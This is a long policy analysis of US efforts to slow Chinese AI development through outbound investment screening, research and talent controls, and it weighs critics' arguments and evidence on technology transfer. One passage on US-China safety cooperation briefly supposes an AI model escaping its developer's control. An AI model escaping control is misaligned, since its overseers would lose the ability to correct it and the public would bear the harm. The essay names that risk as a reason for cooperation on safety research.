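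If investment screening achieves nothing, American investors will have missed some profits, and Congress can let the programme end. The COINS Act's provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Research partnerships, once cut off, may be much harder to restore, because the students will have trained elsewhere and the professors will have found other partners. A government unsure how much any restriction would slow China therefore has reason to try screening, which puts less at risk.

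This reasoning assumes that universities do not drop lawful projects out of caution. If they do, the rule will harm science more than its text suggests.

### What the government learns from notices

Many supporters of screening wanted investors to have to notify the government of deals, even without a ban. In July 2023, the Senate voted 91 to 6 for a plan that only required notices, according to *A New National Security Instrument*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Investors would have had to notify the government 14 days before completing a deal, not afterwards as they do now. Advance notice would at least have let officials raise concerns before the money moved.

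The main benefit of screening is information. CNAS's commentary *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023) reports that 243 American investors made 760 deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2023. Such totals do not show how advanced a company's technology was or whether its investors gave any help. Kilcrease says that existing data often leave out the technology involved, and that private deals are especially hard to see because the parties have to disclose little. Chinese pressure on Western firms that research companies for investors has made the problem worse.

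A notice identifies the investor, the Chinese company, the deal and the relevant technology. Officials may learn of an unfamiliar start-up or see American investment concentrating in a field where it is not yet prohibited. The Commerce Department can compare the notices with what it knows about supply chains. In *Better Investment Barriers* (2024), Elaine Dezenski of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, called for the government to collect basic information on these investments as a first step toward a working screening system.

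Scrutiny may also change investors' behaviour. One White House official said in 2023 that venture and private equity firms had begun to respond before any rule existed, because the government kept talking about its concerns. Craig Singleton, also of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Wiseman and Tang that the October 2026 proposal signals to markets that Washington is tracking where American capital goes. Neither gave figures, and investors had other reasons to leave China at the time, including its weaker economy.

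Kilcrease wanted the notices to cover passive investments too, at least at first. Officials could then have compared companies that received only American money with companies that also received help. The Treasury Department focused on investments likely to bring both, so its roughly 100 notices are of little use for testing whether the help made a difference.

### China's own money

One objection to screening is that China has plenty of money and can replace whatever Americans withdraw. The White House officials agreed that China has enough money. "China doesn't need our money," one of them said, because it exports more capital than it imports, but it lacks know-how. Kilcrease likewise expects little from restricting broad flows of money, since passive investment is the easiest kind to replace.

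Some of the law's supporters in Congress make a different argument, which the objection weakens more. Senator John Cornyn, a sponsor of the COINS Act, told the Senate that every American dollar invested in a Chinese company goes towards potential weapons production (Office of Senator John Cornyn, *Ahead of House Passage, Cornyn Praises Long-Awaited Outbound Investment Measures*, 2025). FDD Action (2025) publicised a coalition letter warning that American capital had helped to build Chinese capabilities in AI and semiconductors. But if a Chinese fund replaces the American money, the company can buy the same equipment and pay the same engineers.

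There is also a moral argument for screening investment. Senator Pete Ricketts said that American capital "shouldn't subsidize the growth of Communist China's military and surveillance state" (Office of Senator John Cornyn, *Cornyn, Cortez Masto, Colleagues’ Outbound Investment Measures Signed into Law*, 2025). Someone can hold this view even if Chinese investors replace every American dollar, just as someone can refuse to sell a weapon that the buyer will get elsewhere. The argument gives Americans a reason to stay out of such deals, but no reason to expect that doing so will slow China's AI development.

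The objection about money does not defeat the know-how argument, but a similar objection applies to the help investors give, because funds from other countries may be able to provide it too. Suppose an American fund could find a start-up a chief scientist in four months, while the start-up alone would need nine. Banning the investment would delay the appointment by five months if no other investor helped, but by only one month if a Singaporean fund could find someone in five. Kilcrease warns that foreign investors can "quickly step in to backfill" for Americans, and she doubts that the United States can make screening work for long by itself.

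She answers that allies should adopt similar rules. The COINS Act directs the administration to encourage this, and Rhodium Group expects it to use trade deals to press partners to align. Such cooperation could limit help from investors in London or Tokyo, but not from experienced investors in Beijing.

### The larger yard of 2026

Another objection is that the October 2026 proposal no longer keeps to a "small yard" of narrowly defined technologies. In May 2023, Paul Rosen, then the Treasury official responsible for investment security, described a "narrow and tailored" programme to the Senate, as Han reported in the South China Morning Post. Rhodium Group describes the 2026 version as "expanding the yard and raising the fence". The Treasury's method has changed too. In biotechnology, Rhodium had expected the department to start with notices so that officials could learn which investments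 were risky, but it proposed broad bans immediately.

Some defenders of screening had wanted it to cover more from the beginning. Dezenski endorsed extending the Biden order to all high-risk technologies under development. Kilcrease thought the order's AI ban was so narrow that it might cover no deals at all, because it applied only to systems intended exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and AI usually has civilian uses as well. She proposed adding a ban based on computing power, and the Treasury Department later included one in Part 850. In a statement to a congressional commission, Bauerle Danzman (2024) recommended a narrower programme, limited to a few sectors, with an "intangible benefits test" to decide which investments it covered.

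Kilcrease's testimony contains the best argument for a wide ban. Officials often cannot separate civilian from military uses in a new field, so she recommended restricting investment across the whole "ecosystem" of an advanced technology. A broad rule is also easier for investors to apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related claim in a press release reproduced in *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), saying the proposal would support open investment by giving investors clarity.

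These replies justify covering civilian AI, but not all AI. Kilcrease wanted technical limits based on how advanced a system was, and the proposal has none for AI. She also wanted the government to assess whether its first bans were working before adding more. Under the COINS Act, the first report to Congress on enforcement is due by June 2027, about three months after the deadline for the final rules.

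The proposal widens the list of technologies but still applies to investments and leaves joint papers alone, so the case for sparing research holds. The wider list does more to weaken the case for requiring notices. Once nearly all Chinese AI deals are illegal, law-abiding investors will have almost none to report, and the Treasury Department will lose a source of information about the companies that worry it most.

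## The case for controlling people and research directly

Some members of Congress who wanted investment screening also think it misses the main problem. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised the inclusion of the COINS Act in the 2025 defence bill, according to the American Institute of Physics. He had also tried to use that bill to cut American universities' research ties with China. The current rules bar an American fund from investing in a Chinese laboratory that trains the largest models, but they let an American engineer work there. The engineer probably matters more than the fund if the government wants to keep expertise at home.

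### What one person can carry

The best-known argument for securing AI companies like defence laboratories is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought that the leading labs guarded their unpublished training methods badly, and that stealing them could help a rival as much as having ten times the computing power or more. For the most advanced work he wanted security clearances, secure buildings, strict separation between projects, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

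An engineer can quickly pass on a training method that took a lab years to find. A lab may spend two years testing a hundred ideas and find five that work at full scale. An engineer who was there can name those five in an afternoon and warn a new employer against trying the rest. Chinese companies have hired senior people from American labs, including Wu Yonghui, who left Google for ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent the same year.

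The risk that a secret will leak grows with the number of people who know it. Suppose 200 engineers know a technique, and each has a 1 per cent chance in a given year of taking it to a rival. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one engineer does so is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. Vetting that halved each engineer's chance would only lower this to 63 per cent. Restricting the technique to 20 people, without any vetting, would lower it to 18 per cent. Defence laboratories therefore tell people only what their jobs require, and background checks alone would probably not be enough to protect an AI company's secrets.

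An investor can sell a stake, but no government can take back a technique once engineers abroad have learned it. Supporters of controls conclude that the government should act before it has proof of serious losses, because it can relax a rule later if it proves unnecessary. But research partnerships are also hard to rebuild, and some scientists who moved elsewhere because of a rule won't return if Congress repeals it. Expertise also becomes outdated. A trick for stabilising last year's models may be useless on next year's, although the judgement of the person who found it stays useful for longer.

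The argument also depends on the stakes. A control that delays a rival is worth having if the harm avoided per month, multiplied by the months of delay, exceeds the control's total drawbacks, including lost science. If the capability would help a rival break into power grids or design biological weapons, the harm avoided each month may be so large that a two-month delay justifies giving up many joint papers. Aschenbrenner added that a longer lead would give American developers time to make their systems safe.

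A large H doesn't help if D is zero, and supporters have little evidence about D. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report on Chinese AI models that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Vetting engineers or banning joint papers would not stop this kind of extraction, known as distillation.

Moolenaar's evidence is mostly about contact between researchers. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Moolenaar, 2026) cites about 2,400 recent publications that involved both Pentagon funding and Chinese institutions, and about 4,350 that linked the Energy Department to Chinese entities. More than half of each group involved China's defence research institutions. Many taxpayers would object to paying for such work whatever came of it, but the counts do not show what the Chinese researchers learned beyond what was published.

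Moolenaar's example from Duke University is more relevant. He said Pentagon-funded research on stealth technology there reached China and reportedly contributed to the J-20 fighter. Accounts of the case centre on Liu Ruopeng, a Chinese doctoral student who returned to China and founded a technology company. US prosecutors never charged him.

### Bills on research ties

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the most sweeping bill in January 2025, shortly after a cheap model from DeepSeek shook American technology shares. He spoke of "cutting China off from American ingenuity" in his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would bar American citizens, permanent residents, companies and universities from doing AI research in China, or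 anywhere else with a Chinese university, laboratory or company, or with a Chinese national working for one. It would also bar them from sending such people information about AI research or receiving it from them.

Hawley's bill has no exception for research meant for publication. Its definition of AI includes any automated process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", so a joint paper on hospital scheduling software could count. The penalties are heavy:

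- fines of up to $1 million for an individual and $100 million for an organisation;
- loss of federal contracts, licences and grants, and no federal financial assistance for five years;
- a civil suit in which the government could recover three times its losses;
- possible deportation for a permanent resident, because the offence would join immigration law's list of aggravated felonies.

A separate ban on importing and exporting AI technology would carry the criminal penalties of export control law, which go up to 20 years in prison.

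Oddly, the bill would restrict investors less than researchers. Americans could not hold shares in a Chinese AI company, or lend to it, if it supported surveillance, human rights abuses or "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian research for its armed forces. They could own shares in other Chinese AI companies but could not write a paper with any of them. The bill would also not cover Chinese students on visas, because they are not "United States persons". Such a student could finish an AI doctorate in California and take a job in Shenzhen, although her former professor could not answer her research questions once she was there. In August 2026 PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed the bill as introduced.

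Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act relied on the threat of losing grants. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), which contains the act's text, no federal agency could fund a university scientist who was affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity", or whose collaborator was. The ban covered ties from the previous five years, unless the scientist or collaborator ended them within 90 days of the act becoming law. A collaborator could be a co-author or a former doctoral student in China. Hostile entities included organisations on twelve government lists, as well as unlisted organisations that were under the "jurisdiction or influence" of an adversary government and did certain kinds of work, such as developing technology with both civilian and military uses. Most Chinese universities with a strong engineering faculty would probably have counted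 as hostile entities.

The act would also have required scientists to get written permission before sharing unpublished results or "expertise" from a project with a hostile entity for five years after the grant ended. The university would have had to certify every year that nobody had done so without permission. Senior officials could have waived the funding bans for reasons of national security. The House passed the act in September 2025 as part of its defence bill, but in December negotiators dropped it from the law that enacted the COINS Act's controls on investors.

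Moolenaar's next attempt, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), is narrower. Recipients of federal research money could not use it to collaborate with an entity on any of more than a dozen government lists, or with "an individual associated with such an entity". Collaboration would include co-authorship, data sharing, visits and joint supervision of students. Researchers could still work with the same people using other money. An agency could waive the ban for research that had a clearly defined scientific or public-health purpose and could not reasonably go ahead otherwise. The bill sets no penalty and leaves enforcement to guidance from the White House's science office. AIP's tracking page, *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026*, lists six Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats. If Congress does not pass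 these bills by the end of its term on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Federal agencies have begun restricting research ties before Congress has acted. According to Moolenaar, the Pentagon has banned research involving entities on the government's restricted lists. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, moved in July 2026 from case-by-case approval to a full ban on work with restricted entities and their employees. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding. In October the Pentagon announced the results of its university audits and the end of more than 80 collaborations,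 according to the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026).

A later administration could reverse these decisions. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026), Moolenaar said his bill "turns their executive actions into law". The annual defence bill, whose negotiated text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December, would also make part of the policy permanent. One section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would put the Pentagon's research security programme into permanent law, and another would extend an existing limit on money for basic research with certain academic institutions. According to the Association of American Universities, the Senate committee's June version of the programme would require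 universities with more than $50 million a year in federal research funding to have a chief research security officer.

### Students, staff and departing researchers

The US government limits foreign students by refusing them visas. President Trump's Proclamation 10043, of May 2020, barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. Representative Riley Moore's Stop CCP VISAs Act, introduced in March 2025, would deny student and exchange visas to all Chinese nationals, so it would exclude a first-year student of French literature as well as a doctoral student in machine learning. The proclamation was narrower and was aimed at the students most likely to help the Chinese military.

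At AI companies, the concern is spying as well as employees changing jobs. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In October, in response to an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI, researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can see (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*). The companies have begun to hire from US intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

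Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that risk-based vetting would let American labs protect national security and still recruit the world's best researchers. This usually means checking people more closely if they have access to more sensitive material. An employer might look for hidden foreign income, or for relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. Someone who fails loses the job, or access to part of the work, but pays no fine. Aschenbrenner's model is stricter because it would keep restricting people who had passed.

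A cooling-off period makes departing researchers wait before joining certain employers, so that some of what they know goes out of date. The newsletter *National Defense Authorization Act Updates* reported that the House's defence bill for 2026 would have barred certain researchers with Pentagon funding from working with foreign entities of concern for three years. Negotiators cut this rule too, according to AIP, and it would not have covered AI engineers whose work the Pentagon did not fund. Many AI companies are in California, where state law voids most contracts that stop an employee from joining a competitor. A company there can pay someone to stay through a long notice period, but it cannot easily stop them from taking another job afterwards.

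Alexander Yen, a doctoral student at Oxford, makes a milder proposal in *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He accepts that researchers will move and rejects copying China, which reportedly restricts its own AI researchers' travel. His main remedy is better funding, so that people want to stay, but he would also have institutions consider "flight risk" when they decide who gets access to leading mentors, computing power and frontier models. Where the public has paid for someone's training, he thinks it may reasonably ask for transparency, a cooling-off period, repayment or reports on later jobs.

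Repayment would recover the public's money but wouldn't keep the knowledge at home, because a company that wants an engineer can pay the bill. Reporting would be more useful because it would show the government where expertise was going, much as notices do for investment, and researchers would still be free to leave. But Yen's terms apply only where there is public funding, and much of the training in frontier AI happens inside private companies.

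### The burden on researchers

Universities' main objection is that these rules would catch too many harmless projects. BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) gives the example of a study that the SAFE Research Act would have barred, in which the US National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities analysed data from 8,575 tumours to find new targets for treatment. In a letter that AIP quotes, two university associations complained of "enormously broad definitions" that would force universities to end many foreign partnerships to keep their federal funding. They preferred to judge risk project by project. Higher-education groups argued in a later letter, published by the veterinary college association AAVMC (2025), that the act duplicates existing rules. More than 750 scholars signed another letter against it, according to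 the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025).

Even a good screening method will mostly flag innocent people when real offenders are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 researchers would pass on something damaging, and a check catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, or about 500 people. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A second interview is a small burden, but losing five years of grants could end a career.

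Moolenaar's 2026 bill partly addresses the complaint about breadth, because a researcher can look up an institution on a list. But the bill does not define which individuals are "associated with" a listed entity. The phrase might cover only current employees, or anyone who once studied at a listed university. In August 2026, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported academics' fears of "near-complete decoupling" over a proposed US rule on federally funded research (*Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling*, 2026).

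Critics also say that such rules will lead employers and universities to treat Chinese nationality, or even Chinese ancestry, as evidence of risk. Supporters answer that their target is institutions. Moolenaar praised the contributions of Chinese Americans in his July statement, but also said that some Chinese policies urge people with family ties to China to acquire expertise for the state. Such pressure is a reason to ask about someone's circumstances, but nationality alone is a poor guide to them. A ban on Chinese nationals would not have affected one of Yen's examples, Charles Lieber, the American chemist who hid his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme while at Harvard and now works in Shenzhen. Yen's other example, Song-Chun Zhu, left the University of California, Los Angeles for Beijing in 2020. Yen attributes the move to generous funding there and to the suspicion that Zhu's identity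 attracted in America.

The freedom to change jobs is harder to reconcile with strict controls. Engineers who move between American companies spread useful methods at home, and workers who cannot leave have little power to ask for better pay or protest unsafe work. A cooling-off rule that covered only certain foreign employers would preserve most of that freedom. Supporters can also point out that people with security clearances already accept limits on what they may disclose and on some foreign contacts and travel. But clearance holders accepted those limits when they took the job, while a new law would bind AI engineers who had not agreed to them. Paying the engineers during the waiting period would make such a law fairer.

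The United States also needs the foreign researchers whom these rules might drive away. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argue that Hawley's bill could stifle American innovation and weaken the technical lead it is meant to protect. A researcher who stays away because of a control may end up working for the rival it was meant to slow. Khawam and Schnabel propose checking people individually and continuing to hire them. But Hawley's bill would ban work with a Chinese university however carefully an American lab had vetted the people involved.

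## The case that such controls divide researchers and hasten self-reliance

Critics of controls on people and research make three different claims, and often run them together:

- Controls fail, because the knowledge leaks by other routes.
- Controls backfire, because they push the target country to build its own capacity and send its researchers home.
- Controls harm the country that imposes them, because it loses students, co-authors and sight of foreign work.

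The claim that controls fail is in tension with the claim that they backfire, because a control that withholds nothing gives the target little reason to build a replacement, unless it fears that later controls will work better. The claim of self-harm doesn't depend on what happens in China, since a control could delay a Chinese lab by a year and still harm American science more than the delay helped the United States.

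Most of these critics object to controls on research and have said little against investment screening. The Association of American Universities (AAU) said in its joint letter against the SAFE Research Act that it was "well aware of the need to prohibit certain types of collaborations". The Asian American Scholar Forum (2026) likewise accepts safeguards against theft and hidden conflicts of interest, but wants officials to assess cases individually.

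Critics of screening itself come mainly from business, and many want to adjust the rules rather than abolish them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Outbound Investment Review Program*, companies told the Treasury Department in 2023 that its broad definition of a US person could make someone both a US person and a covered foreign person. C4IP (2026), an intellectual property advocacy group, supports the security aims of the October 2026 proposal but fears unintended harm to American biotechnology. The three claims therefore count more against the bills by Hawley and Moolenaar than against the Treasury Department's programme.

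### Knowledge that leaks anyway

In *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022), an expert committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, judged it "likely infeasible" to stop rivals from matching many American technologies by restricting access to them. During the Cold War, the United States could guard spy satellites without slowing ordinary commerce, because military and commercial technology were fairly separate. Companies now develop much of the technology that armies use, and they build it on shared foundations such as the internet and chip-making methods. Restricting one of those foundations also restricts the harmless products that depend on it.

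The committee also found that foreign competition comes increasingly from countries that copy the American way of organising research, and less from theft. These countries build good laboratories, fund science and attract talented people. Withholding a particular technique does little against a country that has learned to develop its own.

The National Academies committee described AI as a technology with limited infrastructure barriers, but training a frontier model now takes thousands of advanced chips, so its suggestion that a newcomer can enter the field cheaply no longer holds at the frontier. Its point about copying institutions is still valid.

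Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, told a congressional commission about some of the other routes. He said that China has tempted or coerced AI researchers into moving there, and that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled AI chips (Lohn, 2026). Moolenaar could accept this and conclude that the government should close those routes too. Leakage counts against controls in general only if closing the remaining routes is impossible or would do too much damage at home.

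Li, of the Singapore research school RSIS, said of restrictions on AI researchers that "What stops moving is the tacit layer", in a Channel NewsAsia report excerpted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). Li regards this as a loss, but it is the result supporters of controls want. However, Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders because they have the contacts and money, while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. If Li is right, the restrictions would hold back many people who know little about frontier training but fail to stop some who know a great deal.

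### Did controls cause Chinese self-reliance?

Denis Simon, a specialist in Chinese science policy, accepts tighter controls in sensitive fields but argues that overly broad ones push talent elsewhere and speed up China's drive to build its own capacity (Simon 2026). He wrote the brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in US foreign policy. In it he describes a "capture effect", by which American universities attract foreign students, bring them into research networks and keep many of them for their most productive years. Lohn, who does not defend Chinese recruitment, says that it benefited from US policies that repelled foreign talent. The usual historical example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who led China's missile programme after the United States deported him in 1955.

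Controls on goods can also backfire by funding Chinese suppliers. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best foreign part buys a worse domestic one, and its money pays for the next version. This effect is weaker for outbound screening, because China already has plenty of capital and has no infant venture capital industry that would grow if foreign investors left.

Supporters of controls reply that China chose self-reliance long before most of the controls existed. Its 2006 science plan aimed to cut dependence on foreign technology to below 30 per cent by 2020. The "Made in China 2025" plan followed in 2015, and in 2017 the government announced that it planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States imposed sweeping controls on AI chips in October 2022, and its outbound investment rules took effect in 2025. Even a National Academies committee that doubted restrictions work wrote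 in 2022 that China had pursued dominance in key technologies for two decades.

These dates show that controls did not create the policy, but they don't show whether controls made it work better. A government can announce a target for domestic parts while its companies keep buying foreign ones. Once the foreign supply becomes unreliable, the companies have their own reason to switch. According to Lohn's testimony, the Chinese government has restricted purchases of American chips, but Chinese companies have smuggled them in anyway. Supporters of controls can point out that Beijing is pursuing self-reliance even where it could buy American chips. Critics can answer that Beijing distrusts American supplies because Washington has cut them off before.

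A fair test would compare China's progress in controlled fields with its progress in fields where it had similar ambitions but faced no comparable controls. Electric cars and batteries favour the supporters of controls, since China became a leading producer of both without an American embargo to provoke it. The comparison is loose, however, because China did not have to displace a foreign supplier in those industries as far ahead as Nvidia was in AI chips. Controls probably strengthened an existing drive for self-reliance, but nobody has measured well by how much.

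How much a backfire matters also depends on timing. Suppose a control sets a Chinese lab back six months, but the domestic effort it provokes makes the lab 10 per cent faster from then on. The lab recovers a tenth of a month every month, so it needs 60 months to get back to where it would have been. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within two years can therefore believe that controls backfire and still want them, though the concern is much greater for anyone who expects a contest lasting decades.

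### What the restricting country loses

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the US AI industry "the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent" in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) attributes enduring American strength to this talent and reports that most of the leading Chinese researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 have stayed. A control that kept out the next such group would deprive American companies of engineers as well as denying China the few who would return.

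The damage could also reach American inventions. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (Esposito, 2026) traced chains of citations from research funded by the US National Science Foundation to the nearest patent. American researchers wrote 83 per cent of the papers at the start of the chains, and American inventors produced about 62 per cent of the patents at the end, but researchers abroad wrote 56 per cent of the papers in between. Esposito then simulated barriers to science by deleting citations that crossed the US border and reconnecting each broken chain by the shortest remaining route.

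| Cross-border citations deleted | Chains ending in US patents | Chains ending in foreign patents | US innovation productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Slight rise | Fall | Fall |
| 50% | Down 11% | Down 7% | Down 9% |
| 100% | Down 16% | Down 64% | Down 50% |

Productivity here means the number of chains ending in US patents, divided by the number of American papers in the middle of those chains. Under complete isolation, it fell by more than half in AI. Much of that fall follows from the definition, because without foreign papers Americans have to write all the intermediate papers instead of 55 per cent of them. That alone would lower the ratio by about 45 per cent, even if the chains did not get longer.

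The simulation is stronger evidence that American invention draws on foreign science than that banning joint work with China would do this much harm. The barriers Esposito simulates cut off Europe and Japan as well as China, and an American barred from working with a Chinese professor can usually still read and cite their papers. A supporter of controls might even welcome the last row, where other countries lose far more than the United States does.

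Critics also fear losing sight of what Chinese scientists are doing. AAU wrote in a letter that ending partnerships "foists a blindfold on the United States" as China moves ahead in some critical technologies. It quoted the Pentagon's August 2025 guidance, in which the department judged that the benefits of open research to its scientists "greatly outweigh" the security gained by controlling fundamental research. The Pentagon has nevertheless been cutting research ties since then.

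Steven Kivelson, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, told China Daily that Chinese laboratories lead the world in many aspects of making and testing quantum materials, and that he needs to understand the details of their experiments. He was commenting on a proposed rule on federally funded research, which the White House budget office published in May 2026. The rule's stated model is the Wolf Amendment, which bars scientists from using NASA money for bilateral work with China. The Senate voted in August to block the rule until 11 December. The Quincy Institute (2026) objects that the rule would end federal support for joint work even in fields with little or no bearing on national security.

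The argument that controls keep Americans from seeing Chinese progress is weaker for AI than for quantum materials. Chinese developers have released many of their models and technical reports, which Americans can study without a Chinese co-author. Direct contact could also reveal what developers don't publish, such as which experiments failed, but Chinese companies have their own reasons to keep that from visitors.

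Some critics have proposed sorting research by risk. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) proposes assessing how a field could cause harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Fields where all three risks are low, such as pure mathematics and earthquake warning, would be green and fully open. Fields with one elevated risk would be yellow, and universities would register projects and consult the government. Fields with two high risks, or one possible catastrophe, would be red and closed to foreigners.

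Wagner and Simon mostly take their red fields from existing government lists of critical technologies, one of which includes artificial intelligence. Read literally, their scheme could close much AI research to Chinese partners unless scientists moved particular subfields to another tier. Their brief also describes the yellow tier inconsistently, reserving it for allies in one place but elsewhere urging Americans to work with China where China leads. The plan is meant to reopen science, but it might do little to reopen AI research, the field that most worries Congress.

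### Sharing safety research with a rival

AI safety researchers have a further reason to want contact with colleagues abroad. If a model could help someone design a pathogen, or could escape its developer's control, the harm would not be confined to one country. Governments that want to agree on limits also need common methods for testing models and checking that the other side is complying.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both sides gained from preventing accidents, and that the early designs were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

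They look for AI topics with the same two properties. For each area, they ask whether joint work would advance AI capabilities generally, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They judge verification and protocols to be the safest areas, and infrastructure and evaluations to be harder ones.

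| Area | What rivals could share | What is risky to share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computing a training run used | Detailed knowledge of chips, or of a data centre's security |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident; general standards for protecting model weights | The measures a particular company uses to protect its weights |
| Infrastructure | Software for running tests | Details of national computing systems; computing power without safeguards on its use |
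| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers; tests in several languages | Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities; tests that reveal weaknesses in cyber defences |

Methods that testers use to draw out a model's abilities are sensitive because developers can use them too. Testers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. A precise test for a dangerous ability can also guide someone who is trying to create that ability. Even a method invented for safety may make models more capable, as happened with training on human ratings of a model's answers.

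Bucknall and colleagues also count joint reviews of the evidence among the safer activities. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the interim version of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024. The report summarised published research, so nobody had to reveal a secret. In the Singapore Consensus of 2025, researchers from 11 countries listed research priorities for building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. Rivals can agree on such a list more easily than they can do the work together, but the list still helps them find problems on which neither side gains by keeping the answer to itself.

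Official contact resumed in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold new AI safety talks, which former officials argued would also help Washington learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

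An incident channel belongs in the safer half of the table. Exchanging testing practices could fall in either half, depending on whether officials share general procedures or the techniques that reveal a model's most dangerous capabilities. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial US–China talks on AI and security for seven years, discussed shared worries about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Both countries need good tests most for these risks, but these tests are also the most dangerous to share.

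The results so far are modest. SCSP (2026) observes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow anything down. By mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two sides need a habit of talking before an emergency, which would make even uneventful meetings useful.

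The talks do show that governments can tighten controls and discuss safety at the same time, since the Treasury Department proposed its wider investment ban the month after the summit in Washington. Investment screening does not restrict joint safety papers, but Hawley's bill would. Under the bill, an American university could be fined for studying AI incidents with Tsinghua University while the two governments set up a channel to report such incidents.

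## Do investors pass on expertise, and can other investors replace them?

Outbound screening can slow the spread of frontier AI expertise only if American investors give Chinese companies help that those companies would otherwise get later or not at all. Economists have studied the effects of cross-border investments like these, but few of their studies are about AI, and some cover investment in the opposite direction.

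### What foreign investors learned from American start-ups

*Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed study of technology transfer, identifies 344 foreign corporations from 32 countries that bought stakes in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. Japanese companies supplied about a quarter of the money, and Chinese companies only a small part.

The economists wanted to know whether inventors in the investor's country learned anything. For each country and patent class (a category of technology), they found the first time a corporation from that country backed an American start-up with patents in that class. They then chose a comparison class in which the country had never made such an investment, but in which its patenting and citations had followed a similar path over the previous five years. For example, if a Japanese company invested in an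 American maker of display screens, they could check whether Japanese patenting then grew faster in displays than in the comparison class.

After a first investment, a country's patenting in the start-up's field rose by about 17 per cent relative to the comparison class, and its citations to patents in that field rose by about 31 per cent. Other ways of assigning start-ups to classes gave rises of 12 to 20 per cent in patenting and 25 to 38 per cent in citations. The two classes did not differ significantly in the five years before the investment, but they did in each of the five years after it. The investing corporations also became nearly twice as likely to cite the start-ups they had backed, which is more direct evidence that the corporations were learning from the start-ups.

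Patenting rose by 23 per cent in fields that draw heavily on academic research, compared with 11 per cent in other fields. Knowledge near the research frontier is harder to learn from a distance, so contact with people who have it is more useful. For Chinese investors, patenting rose by about 49 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for all countries by the same calculation, but the Chinese investments were few and recent.

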